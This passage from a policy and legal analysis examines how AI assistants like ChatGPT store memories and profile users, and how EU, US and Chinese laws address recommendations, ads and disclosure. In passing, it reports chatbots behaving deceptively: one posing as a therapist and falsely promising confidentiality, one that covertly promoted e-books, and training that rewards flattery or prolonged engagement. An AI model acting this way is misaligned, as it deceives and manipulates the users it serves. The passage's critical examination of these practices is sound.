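In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, mostly students in their twenties, about memory in ChatGPT. Some thought ChatGPT remembered things only within one conversation. Others thought remembering meant training the model on what they had typed. A third group was more accurate, describing a system that picks out or summarizes details to keep. Several said they didn't know how it worked, and one wasn't sure ChatGPT had a memory at all.

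These beliefs affect what people do. Someone who thinks closing a conversation erases it has no reason to look for a memory setting, and may share things they would otherwise keep private. Someone who confuses memory with training could turn memory off and believe this stops OpenAI from training on their chats, which a separate setting controls.

People who knew about the memory feature didn't always manage it. One participant had turned it on but never opened the page for managing it. Another knew how to delete a memory but doubted that this removed it from the company's database. This participant had already found and understood the setting, so a better label or shorter menu would not have settled the doubt.

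Eighteen interviews can reveal misunderstandings but not how common they are. OpenAI has also changed ChatGPT since the interviews. One participant complained that ChatGPT showed what it had saved but not which memories it had used, which the Sources list now partly addresses.

None of this research shows how many people review their memories or turn memory off. The nearest figure is from OpenAI, which says that at least 70% of people using its health feature let ChatGPT use their data without asking them first. These people had made the effort to connect health records, so they were probably more comfortable sharing data than most users. Some may also have agreed because they were tired of being asked.

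### A panel that appears when a message is sent

A company could show users the settings instead of waiting for them to look. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) tested this on a copy of ChatGPT's interface. When someone tried to send a message containing a name, address, phone number or similar detail, a panel opened beside the conversation. It listed the details and let the user remove them, make them vaguer or replace them with fake ones. It also had buttons that led directly to the settings for memory and model training.

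Ten computer science students used the chatbot for tasks such as summarizing documents and writing emails, first without the panel and a few days later with it. They didn't know the study was about privacy. In the first session, eight showed no sign of thinking about sensitive information, and the students disclosed most of what the documents contained. In the second session, they removed or disguised most of it before sending.

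The students learned much less about settings from the panel. Before the study, none of the ten mentioned turning off memory as a way to protect sensitive information. At least a week after the second session, two did, and the number who mentioned opting out of training had fallen from two to one. By contrast, all ten could now describe ways to disguise details in a message, up from three. The students had practised disguising details with nearly every message, while a setting needs changing only once, so they may have had less reason to remember the settings.

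They also paid less attention to anything that took extra reading. Only two opened the panel's privacy Q&A, and only one of them read any of it. Two found the repeated interruptions tedious at times.

The panel always came second, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from guessing what the researchers were interested in. Computer science students are also likely to find settings easier than most people do. The panel checked for details that identify someone, so the mattress buyer could type "I have a bad back and not much money" without triggering it, even though that is the kind of remark that ends up in a stored profile.

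### Are people content, or does the design put them off?

If few people change a setting, a company can say that the rest are happy with the default, and critics can reply that the company made the setting hard to find and use. Each could be right about some people, and the evidence so far doesn't show how many are in each group.

Several results suggest that people are content with the feeds they get. In the six-country survey, 56% preferred some form of personalized feed. In their 2025 experiment, Hsu and colleagues put a slider on the screen so that nobody had to search for it, and only about 30% of people used it. But those people were browsing someone else's selection of posts for a minute and had little reason to care what it contained. When Twitter users saw similar sliders in the follow-up tests, most with their own feeds, more than 60% used them.

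The 2019 Facebook interviews give mixed evidence on whether people's settings match what they want. When the researchers guided people through the settings one by one, 94% changed at least one, which suggests that nearly everyone had a setting they didn't want. Yet they left most of the settings as they were, and having an interviewer beside them may have made them feel they ought to change something.

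Other people are resigned, which looks the same as being content from the outside. One of the Facebook users refused even to look for the ad setting, because "the Zuck wants money and ads are how he does it." Making the setting easier to find would not help this person, who needs a reason to believe that the company would offer it and respect it.

Instagram and TikTok could use data they already have to check whether people keep the default ad settings because the controls are hard to find. Users of the two apps were about equally likely to want more privacy than the default for ads (64% on Instagram and 62% on TikTok), but 77% of Instagram users found the setting hard to locate, compared with 33% on TikTok. If this difficulty stops people, a much larger share of TikTok users should have turned personalized ads off. If the shares are similar, most people probably don't care enough to act,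 or don't expect it to help. The comparison would be rough, since the two apps attract different users.

A randomized trial would give a clearer answer. An AI company could leave memory on for one group of new users, with the switch in its usual place in the settings. It could give a second group a short explanation and ask whether they want memory, with two equally prominent buttons and neither preselected. If 5% of the first group turn memory off and 8% of the second group decline it, most people are content with the default. If 40% of the second group decline it, the default and the hidden switch were the main reasons so few people in the first group turned it off.

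The company would need to ask both groups again after a month or two, because people can't judge memory well until they have used it. It should also check whether they know that the assistant remembers things between conversations, since people can't be content with a feature they don't know about. OpenAI already tests versions of ChatGPT on small groups of users, so it could run this trial without building anything new, and it presumably knows how many people have turned memory off.

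## Do the EU's rules on recommender systems cover AI assistants?

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to explain how their recommender systems choose what to show, and requires the largest services to offer a version that doesn't use profiling. Lawmakers adopted it in 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which puts it in the Act's most demanding tier. Some of the strictest duties will therefore apply to ChatGPT, but it is unclear whether they cover most of what people use it for.

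### What the articles require, and of whom

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) treats online platforms and online search engines differently. A platform, such as Instagram or YouTube, stores what its users provide and shows it to the public. A search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites. Both face extra duties once they reach 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Five of the Act's articles matter most for recommendations and ads.

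| Article | What the company must do | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Avoid interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or seriously impair their ability to choose freely | Online platforms |
| 26 | Label each ad, name the advertiser and whoever paid, and explain the main reasons the user sees it; never target ads by profiling with sensitive data | Online platforms |
| 27 | Explain the main parameters of recommender systems, and put any choice between versions where the recommendations appear | Online platforms |
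| 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling | Very large platforms and search engines |
| 39 | Keep a public, searchable archive of ads | Very large platforms and search engines |

The "main parameters" in Article 27 are the criteria that matter most in deciding what a user sees. A platform's terms and conditions must state them in plain language, with the reasons for their relative importance and any ways to change them. Freshfields' *DSA decoded # 10* (2026), a law firm guide, gives watch history, time spent, location and user ratings as examples. It adds that platforms don't have to list every parameter or publish the weights.

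A video site's notice might read: "We mainly recommend videos similar to those you have watched, because past viewing is the best guide to what you will enjoy. Your location and other viewers' ratings matter less. You can clear your watch history in the settings." This would help a user understand why gardening videos keep appearing, but it describes the system's inputs and leaves its objective vague. The system could be ranking videos by expected enjoyment or by expected viewing time. Expected viewing time is arguably a main parameter that belongs in the notice, but a company might prefer to call it relevance.

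YouTube's wording beside its watch history setting is even vaguer. EDRi's *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026) quotes the claim that turning the history on will make recently watched videos "easy to find and improve recommendations in YouTube and other Google products." Users can learn from this that their history affects recommendations, but not how much, or what counts as an improvement. The fuller explanation belongs in the terms and conditions.

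### Bits of Freedom against Meta

Article 27 also requires the control for choosing between versions of a feed to be "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the service where the recommendations appear. A court in Amsterdam was the first to rule on what this means, in a case that the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom brought against Meta.

Facebook and Instagram already had feeds that didn't use profiling, but Bits of Freedom (2025) said that these were hidden behind a logo and that people who chose one lost direct access to features such as private messages. The apps also returned them to Meta's own feed the next time they opened them. According to *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right* (Golunova, 2025), Bits of Freedom and other groups complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025. Bits of Freedom sued after Meta refused its demands and talks failed.

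The court ruled against Meta on October 2, 2025. It reasoned that choosing a feed without profiling is a deliberate act, and that moving to another part of the app doesn't show that the user wants to undo it. People who have to choose again every time will tire of it. DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025) notes that the court called this a "dark pattern", a term that appears in the Act's introductory recitals but not in Article 25 itself.

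The court ordered Meta to preserve a user's choice when the user moves around the app or closes it, and to make the choice easy to reach on specific screens. If Meta failed to comply, it would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

Meta said the changes would take at least six to twelve months, according to DSA Observatory. The appeal court suspended the order until the end of the year, and Meta says it made the changes on January 6, 2026, about three months after the ruling. Around 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March because, Meta said, it was still fixing technical problems.

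Bits of Freedom (2026) reports that Meta withdrew all its substantive objections one working day before the appeal hearing. The March 10 judgment, *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (Amsterdam Court of Appeal, 2026), therefore deals mainly with whether the case was urgent and how large the penalty should be. The court doubled the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million because Meta could afford the lower amount and would reach it quickly. It rejected Bits of Freedom's request for a €100 million maximum.

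The court rejected one of Bits of Freedom's arguments, that a small "v" beside the words "For You" didn't make it clear enough that Instagram users could switch feeds there. It found it plausible that people recognize the symbol as a drop-down menu. A company can therefore satisfy this court without writing "feed without profiling" anywhere on the main screen. The court didn't examine the loss of features in the alternative feed, because Bits of Freedom had not attached a claim to that complaint.

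Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. In August 2026, the appeal was still pending, but Meta seemed to be complying with all the orders, according to Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026). The group had found this surprisingly hard to establish because Meta was showing users different versions of the same screen to see which worked best. Testers who saw an unexpected screen couldn't tell whether it was an experiment, a bug or a breach of the order.

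The ruling is a weaker precedent than two court victories suggest. Only the first court considered whether Meta had broken the DSA, and it did so in fast-track proceedings. Meta says it complies, and it plans to contest the point in full proceedings (Sterling, 2026, *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*). The orders cover only users in the Netherlands. The Dutch government has also told the lower house of parliament that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the DSA means.

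### The complaint against YouTube

EDRi sent its complaint about YouTube to the Belgian communications regulator in March 2026. It had tested the website and the apps in February and found that people could avoid recommendations based on profiling only by turning off their watch history, which meant losing the record of what they had watched.

This took at least five steps on the website and seven in the Android app, and none of the screens showed that recommendations without profiling existed. Afterwards, the home page was blank except for a prompt to turn the history back on, which took two clicks. YouTube still recommended videos beside whatever the user was watching, and EDRi presumes that these recommendations didn't use profiling.

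EDRi argues that the blank page breaks Article 38, which requires an alternative for each recommender system, including the one on the home page. It suggests filling the page with videos popular with everyone. Google could reply that a page with no recommendations already complies because it involves no profiling. EDRi's reading seems closer to the article's purpose of giving people an alternative they might want to use. Its objection to the long route through the menus has firmer support in the text, because seven steps are hard to describe as direct and easy access.

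The Commission could settle such arguments with guidance, but it has not officially interpreted the accessibility rule. Meta has used this to argue that the Commission and European regulators should decide the matter, not national courts. DSA Observatory considers Meta's argument legally unsound because private parties can enforce the Act in court, but it also asks why the Commission has done so little on the subject.

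Part of the reason may be that the Commission lacks evidence. In August 2025, its enforcement team invited bids for research on how people interact with recommender systems, including how often they switch to a version without profiling. The Commission has been more active on addictive design, and in July 2026 it reached the preliminary view that Meta had not adequately assessed the risks of features such as highly personalized recommendations. DSA Observatory suggests that the Commission may prefer to reject bad designs rather than prescribe a good one, because companies could easily challenge a prescribed design on technical grounds.

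### Why ChatGPT counts as a search engine

OpenAI reported about 159 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it responds to all kinds of prompts and can also search the web. OpenAI has until January 2027, four months from notification, to meet the additional duties. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gives the end of November as the deadline, but the Commission enforces these rules, and four months from August 31 is the end of December. A breach can cost a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*.

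A traditional search engine returns links, whereas ChatGPT usually writes a few paragraphs. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued six months before the designation that this difference shouldn't matter, since the Act defines a search engine as a service that returns results "in any format". The argument also required ChatGPT to be an intermediary, a service that handles information from others. The article suggested that ChatGPT qualifies as a hosting service because it stores users' feedback to tailor later results. This step is less convincing, because keeping information about users differs from hosting their content. The Commission reached the same conclusion about search, though a court could still examine the reasoning.

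The classification depends on the product around the model. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* cites a Commission source who said that ChatGPT resembles a search engine because it can direct people to websites. The source added that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is. An assistant inside a social network might therefore come under the rules for platforms, while a separate app giving the same advice about mattresses would not.

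### Which duties a search engine has

Articles 25 to 27 apply to online platforms. The Commission classified Reddit and Roblox as platforms because their users publish content through them. It gave no such reason for ChatGPT, where most conversations are private. On a plain reading, OpenAI doesn't have to publish a main parameters notice for ChatGPT, and Article 25 doesn't prohibit manipulative design in it.

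Lawyers' descriptions differ on whether Article 27's duty to explain parameters in the terms and conditions applies to search engines. Freshfields states that it doesn't apply to search engines of any size. Burges Salmon lists "recommender system transparency" among the duties that follow designation, and Verfassungsblog (2023) described Article 27 as covering all online platforms, not just very large platforms and search engines. The text supports Freshfields, because the drafters included search engines in Articles 38 and 39 but left them out of Article 27. Burges Salmon doesn't cite a specific article, so it may mean a different duty.

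Article 38 is harder to interpret. It requires very large search engines to offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, but the definitions, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)*, describe a recommender system as one "used by an online platform". Under a literal reading, a search engine can't have a recommender system, so Article 38 would require nothing of it. The definition of an advertisement has the same flaw, so a literal reading would also exempt search engines from keeping the ad archive that Article 39 requires.

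Courts usually avoid readings that make part of a law pointless, and this one would make two parts pointless. The European Parliament also summarized the Act as requiring both very large platforms and very large search engines to offer recommendations without profiling. OpenAI should therefore expect Article 38 to apply at least to ChatGPT's search function.

It is less certain that OpenAI would have to make this option easy to find. Article 38 begins "In addition to the requirements set out in Article 27", which EDRi takes to mean that the alternative must meet Article 27's standard of accessibility. That reading holds for YouTube, which Article 27 already covers as a platform. Article 27 does not itself cover search engines, so the phrase could extend the standard to them, or it could merely mean that platforms have both duties. The Act's recitals support the broader reading, under which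 very large platforms and search engines should both make the choice directly accessible where recommendations appear. But recitals only guide interpretation, so OpenAI could still argue that a switch deep in the settings is enough.

Even if Article 27 applied, users would learn only part of what they might want to know. A notice could tell the mattress buyer that ChatGPT chooses web pages mainly by how well they match the question, then by their reliability, and sometimes by what it remembers about the user. The notice wouldn't have to cover the weight of thumbs-up clicks in training, which affects how ChatGPT responds to the buyer's plans but isn't obviously a criterion for selecting information.

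Likewise, only some of the Act's rules on ads apply to OpenAI. From January, it must keep a public archive showing each ad, who paid for it, the main criteria for targeting it and how many people it reached. Researchers could use the archive to look for favouritism toward advertisers. But Article 26, which requires an ad to be explained to the person looking at it, applies only to platforms, as does the Act's ban on using sensitive data to target ads. OpenAI already labels its ads and offers an explanation in a menu. Data protection law may also prevent it from using the buyer's bad back to target ads.

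### Does a written answer "prioritize" information?

Article 38 applies to an answer only if a recommender system helped produce it. Leaving aside its reference to platforms, the definition of a recommender system covers automated systems that suggest or prioritize specific information for users, including in response to a search, or otherwise determine its order or prominence.

Suppose ChatGPT searches for mattresses, finds 40 pages, reads six of them and names one mattress in its first sentence. Choosing six of the 40 pages clearly fits the definition, because search engines have always done this. Naming one mattress first also gives it prominence, arguably more than the top link on a results page gets, because the user may never see the other 39 pages.

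The definition fits the rest of the answer less well, because a model that explains how foam softens with age is composing sentences, not ordering existing items. If every sentence counted as "suggested" information, a translation or a birthday poem would be a recommendation too. A workable boundary would include the choice of sources and products but exclude the wording around them. In practice the two overlap, since describing one mattress enthusiastically and another coolly can rank them as effectively as a numbered list.

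The Commission would find it awkward to read the rules on recommender systems very narrowly. If ChatGPT is a search engine because its written answers count as search results, then choosing what goes into those answers looks a lot like ranking results.

### Does the designation cover ordinary chat?

Many answers involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159 million search users are only some of ChatGPT's users in the EU, and that most people's experience of it isn't searching. The designation doesn't seem to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging service. By that analogy, the strictest duties would cover only ChatGPT's search function.

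They also see a case for a broader reading. Under Article 34, OpenAI must assess the risks of its service "and its related systems", and the chat function could be such a system. The Commission's announcement also mentions powers to investigate related systems "where applicable". But Article 38, which requires an option without profiling, doesn't mention related systems. So OpenAI might have to assess how ordinary chat affects people's mental health, but not have to offer a version of chat without profiling.

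This boundary would be very hard for users to see. The mattress buyer may have a right to results without profiling if ChatGPT searches the web, but may have no such right if it answers from what the model learned in training. In both cases, the buyer types the question into the same box and may get a similar answer.

The broader reading matters most for what regulators can find out. According to Freshfields, they can ask a designated company to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithmic systems, and can request data that could include training datasets. The Commission could presumably ask which reward signals affect how ChatGPT selects its sources. If chat counts as a related system, the Commission might also ask about the signals that encourage flattery, which outsiders could not discover in April 2025. Each request must be necessary for checking compliance with the Act, and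 OpenAI could object that answering would expose trade secrets.

Vetted researchers will be able to request unpublished data about ChatGPT too. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI answers take readers away from news sites. Regulators and researchers could use these powers to gather evidence about ChatGPT's effective objective, but the public would see it only if they published it.

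### A web search without profiling

ChatGPT can add personal details to a web search. If Article 38 applies, OpenAI has to offer a version of that search without profiling, so it matters whether using a given detail counts as profiling. Under the Act, which uses the definition from data protection law, profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's health, finances or preferences. Freshfields summarizes the required option as one where the system doesn't use personal data to infer anything beyond what the user entered. For a mattress search, that test gives clear results only in extreme cases.

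| What ChatGPT adds to or uses in the search | Does it involve profiling? |
|---|---|
| "Under $500", which the user typed in the question | Almost certainly not |
| A saved memory that the user has a tight budget | Arguable: the user said it, but ChatGPT decided to keep it and apply it to a new question |
| A conclusion from many chats that the user is short of money and has chronic pain | Very likely |
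| An unwritten guess about income from the user's wording | Probably, if it affects which pages ChatGPT selects |

OpenAI could argue that it already meets Article 38's requirement, because users can turn memory off and the setting stays off. This argument is reasonable for the second and third rows, but EDRi's objection to YouTube applies here too. Someone who turns off the assistant's memory to get neutral search results also loses it for drafting emails or planning meals, just as YouTube users have to give up their watch history. A temporary chat avoids this, but the user has to start a new one each time, and the Amsterdam court objected to making people repeat their choice.

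ChatGPT would come closer to what that court ordered for Facebook and Instagram if it had a separate switch beside the search function and kept the user's setting. With the switch off, ChatGPT would search using only the words in the current conversation. The mattress buyer could then compare results with and without the saved budget.

Such a switch would not address the last row of the table. A social media company can avoid profiling by sorting posts by date, but an assistant has to process the user's words to answer, and its model may infer the user's income from them. Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to steer models toward having no information about a user's background, and generally failed. If regulators decided that these inferences count as profiling, OpenAI might be able to keep them out of the search query, but nobody has yet shown how to stop them from affecting the answer.

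## Which other laws give users a right to know or to object?

The DSA applies to particular kinds of service, so ChatGPT's search function may need an option without profiling while its ordinary chat may not. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, applies to any kind of service that handles information about an identifiable person, including saved memories, past chats and advertising profiles. Other laws cover narrower subjects such as paid placement, companion chatbots and personalized prices. Very few require a company to tell anyone what its assistant is optimizing for.

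### Seeing and correcting the stored profile

Under the GDPR, a company must tell people what it uses their data for, its legal basis for doing so, who receives the data and how long it keeps it. The stated purpose is the closest of these to saying what an AI assistant is optimized for, but it can be very general. For example, a company could truthfully say "We use conversations to improve our models" whether it rewards or penalizes flattery in training.

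Users have stronger rights over the data itself. They can request a copy, as the participants in Dash and colleagues' study did, and can require the company to correct mistakes. They can also have data erased in several situations, such as when the company no longer needs it. If the mattress buyer mentioned stiffness from a long drive and ChatGPT recorded it as chronic back pain, the buyer could demand a correction even if the settings page had no option for making one.

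The right to object has more gaps. If someone objects to a company using their data for direct marketing, the company must stop, and must also stop any profiling behind it. For most other commercial uses, the right applies only if the company relies on its "legitimate interests", and the company may continue if it has compelling grounds. The right doesn't apply where the company needs the data to perform its contract with the user. An AI company could argue that remembering a budget is part of the service the user signed up for. If that argument succeeded, the buyer could object to a mattress ad based on the budget, but not to a recommendation based on it.

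The Digital Markets Act, which covers a few very large companies, restricts how they combine personal data. Google, for example, needs users' consent to combine data from Search or YouTube with data from its other services. The European Commission found Meta in breach of the Act in April 2025. According to the Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025), Meta committed to let people on Facebook and Instagram choose to share less data and see ads that are less personalized from January 2026. This choice does not cover what Meta AI writes.

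### Whether a guess is personal data

Under EU law, a guess that a company stores about a user, such as "probably low income", is the user's personal data even if it is wrong. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a marked exam script, that personal data include opinions and assessments as well as facts. In 2022 it ruled that data which indirectly reveal a sensitive trait get the same extra protection as the trait itself. But the user may find a guess harder to correct than a fact, because the company can reply that it accurately recorded an estimate.

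The law is less settled for the inferred profile. Information doesn't have to be in words to count as personal data under the GDPR, and a number inside a model that changes which mattress someone sees arguably relates to that person. But the company normally has no reason to save that number, and under the GDPR's introductory recitals, companies shouldn't keep data just to be able to answer possible requests. A buyer who asked for a copy of the model's estimate of their income would probably get nothing, without the company breaking the law.

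California's privacy law lists inferences used to build a profile as personal information. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that companies must disclose such inferences on request, including ones they generate themselves, though they don't have to reveal trade secrets. Since 2025 the law has specified that personal information can exist inside AI systems that can output it. That wording more clearly covers a fact that a model memorized in training than a temporary estimate of a user's income.

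### Explaining an automated decision

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer's credit too low. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2025.

According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the judgment, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell them how much the result would have changed with different data. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, since most people couldn't understand it.

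For the mattress buyer, such an explanation might read: "We used your saved budget and your bad back. Without the budget, we would have suggested a $900 mattress." This would be more useful than a list of sources because it would show how much the budget mattered. The company could produce it by running the question several times with and without the saved memory.

The buyer probably has no right to it, though. A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* connects the ruling to the GDPR's provisions on automated individual decisions. These provisions apply when a machine alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a phone contract can qualify, and so could an assistant's rejection of a loan application, but advice about a mattress almost certainly doesn't.

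Under the ruling on trade secrets, a company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests. National law can't impose a blanket exclusion on access to trade secrets. An AI company asked to explain a significant decision could therefore keep its training weights from the public, but it couldn't withhold them from the authority or court just by calling them secret.

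### The AI Act's hidden answer

The EU's AI Act requires companies to design assistants so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty is more useful for a shop's support chat named "Emma" than for ChatGPT, whose users already know that it is AI. The law firm Morrison Foerster's third-quarter review, *European Digital Compliance* (2026), includes the Act's transparency duties among the new developments.

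Since February 2025, the Act has also banned systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques, or techniques people can't consciously perceive. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It can apply even if the company never intended to distort anyone's decisions. The chatbot that secretly promoted e-books in Salvi and colleagues' experiment would probably escape the ban because a free book does little harm. An assistant that used similar methods to push expensive loans on people in debt would be more likely to be banned.

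The EU AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document a model's objective for regulators, but it contains no general duty to tell users what an assistant's objective is. An annex lists the details they must record, including "what the model is designed to optimise for", training methods and key design choices. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request this documentation and must keep it confidential.

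This is the closest thing in European law to an answer to the user's question, but the user can't read it. It may also be incomplete, because a company could describe what it designed the model to do and leave out a measure, such as daily return rates, that it later used to choose between finished versions.

### Product searches and the Digital Fairness Act

EU consumer law addresses shopping more directly, with rules in force since 2022. A site that lets people search for products from different sellers must explain the main criteria behind the ranking and their relative importance. Anyone who returns results for a product search must also disclose ads and payments for a higher position. The law defines ranking as the relative prominence given to products, whatever technology is used to present them, so an AI assistant that names one mattress first in a paragraph could be ranking products.

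A retailer selling only its own goods doesn't have to explain its ranking criteria, so the shop whose hidden instructions favour its own mattresses is exempt, though it still must not mislead customers about them. Search engines are also exempt from this duty, but a separate 2019 regulation requires them to publish a plain-language description of their main ranking criteria. OpenAI may therefore already have to publish one for ChatGPT's search function, even if the DSA doesn't require it. In November 2025, the Commission proposed repealing the 2019 regulation.

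The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on November 11, would replace the directive behind these consumer rules with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Parliament and the member states' Council have yet to take positions, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The new rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

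Because ChatGPT is classed as a search engine, the DSA leaves gaps in its coverage, and the proposal would fill two of them. It would ban manipulative interfaces for every business with an online interface. It would also ban businesses other than online platforms from targeting ads by profiling with sensitive data. In its impact assessment, the Commission had favoured a broader ban on personalized ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog found no such rule in the proposal's article on ads.

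*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision". A company could then break consumer law by misleading someone into staying in a conversation, even if it sold them nothing.

Companies would also have to provide an off switch for addictive features. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), these include certain AI interactions. The Commission considered but rejected having such features off by default, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Yet in its consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported action on addictive design wanted people to have to opt in. Few people find settings or change defaults, so an off switch is likely to protect far fewer users than having the features off by default.

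The part of the proposed Digital Fairness Act most relevant to an assistant's objective covers automated systems that make contracts, such as purchases, on a consumer's behalf. According to Dolejš's article in the Czech trade press, *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, companies would have to provide clear tools for setting the system's parameters. On first use, the consumer would have to choose whether to approve every contract, only certain kinds (such as those above a maximum price) or none.

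A duty to inform consumers is meant to stop such agents from becoming "double agents" that also serve someone else. The law professor Christoph Busch calls these articles the most innovative part of the proposal, though Busch is hardly neutral, since the Commission's impact assessment cites Busch's work on the subject. The European Law Institute's *ELI Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making* had already paired letting users set an assistant's parameters with disclosing the pre-set ones. That disclosure matters most to people who never change a setting. An assistant that only recommends a mattress and leaves the user to buy it would probably fall outside the proposed articles.

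### What American law adds

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, including by leaving out something important. If OpenAI's claim that ads don't influence answers were false, the FTC could sue, though a vaguer promise would be harder to challenge. In 2013, FTC staff told search engines to distinguish paid results from others and said voice assistants should do so audibly. This was only guidance, but hiding payment for a recommendation could still be deceptive.

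In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test their companion chatbots and make money from users' engagement. Such an order can uncover metrics that no user could demand, though the companies send their answers to the agency, not to users.

California gives residents the right to see, correct and delete their data. From January 2027, its rules on automated decisions will require businesses to give notice, explain the logic and often let people opt out. The rules cover only significant decisions about finance, housing, education, employment and healthcare, and they exclude advertising.

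The state's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must make clear that it is AI. If the company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage more use. Legislators removed that provision, so the law still allows companies to train a model to keep teenagers chatting.

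State laws like these face political opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### New York's eleven words

Under a New York law in effect since November 2025, most businesses that use an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price must display this sentence near it: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA."

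The notice takes less than three seconds to read at the speed McDonald and Cranor used. The wording is fixed, so a company can't test softer versions. The notice appears while the customer can still check another shop. But it doesn't show which data the company used or whether the price went up as a result, and a customer who got a discount sees the same words.

The National Retail Federation challenged the law as compelled speech, and a federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025. American courts give governments more room to require factual, uncontroversial statements than to require opinions. A notice that a shop had paid for a recommendation could probably meet that standard, but a notice saying "This assistant is designed to keep you talking" would invite a dispute about whether it was true.

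### China's off switch

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, are broader. A company must tell users clearly that it uses such an algorithm and publish the algorithm's basic principles, purpose and main workings. It may not design algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. It must offer users either a version that doesn't target their personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. It must also let them select or delete the tags used to target them.

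These rules come closest to requiring public disclosure of a stated objective, and their definition of a recommendation algorithm includes systems that generate content. They work best for a feed, where a user might find the tag "interested in mattresses" and delete it. An assistant could similarly let users delete stored memories. But when a language model makes a passing guess about a user, there is no tag to delete, and turning off the algorithm that writes the answer would leave the user with no assistant.

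### When the company changes hands

Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its assets included data about an estimated 21 million users. According to Dupré (2026), in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*, the data included locations, risk scores and chats that were often intimate.

*Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 42 attorneys general opposed the plan. The company argued that its privacy policy allowed the transfer. A clause in the policy, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Privacy Policy*, permits the company to disclose certain information in connection with a sale of its assets. But a user might have relied instead on what a chatbot said. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026)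 describes a chatbot posing as a therapist that told testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

US bankruptcy law requires an independent privacy ombudsman when a company plans to sell personal data in breach of its privacy policy. A policy with a broad transfer clause can therefore remove this requirement. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that a Justice Department official, 39 states and Washington, D.C. asked for an ombudsman. The judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it.

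In early December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the platform with a bid of just over $32 million, or about $1.50 for each of the 21 million users. The price also covers the brand, the apps and the AI models. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that chats will move to the buyer so that users can keep their accounts. Dupré had reported that at least 2.1 million of the users were minors, but the company says the sale excludes under-18s' accounts and data. The sale still needed court approval, and a hearing was scheduled for December 7 and 8.

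California residents can normally opt out of the sale of their data, but the state's law doesn't count a transfer to a new owner in bankruptcy as a sale. *The New Distressed Asset*, an article by the law firm Spencer Fane, warns that such a transfer may not override duties under the GDPR or California law, so users could still ask the new owner to delete their chats. The new owner could also change the characters' instructions, retrain the models or add advertising. Smirks and Pangs has committed to maintaining high safety and privacy standards, but no general federal rule would require it to tell users that the characters' objective had changed.

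### The laws compared

| Law | What the company must tell | What users can change | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
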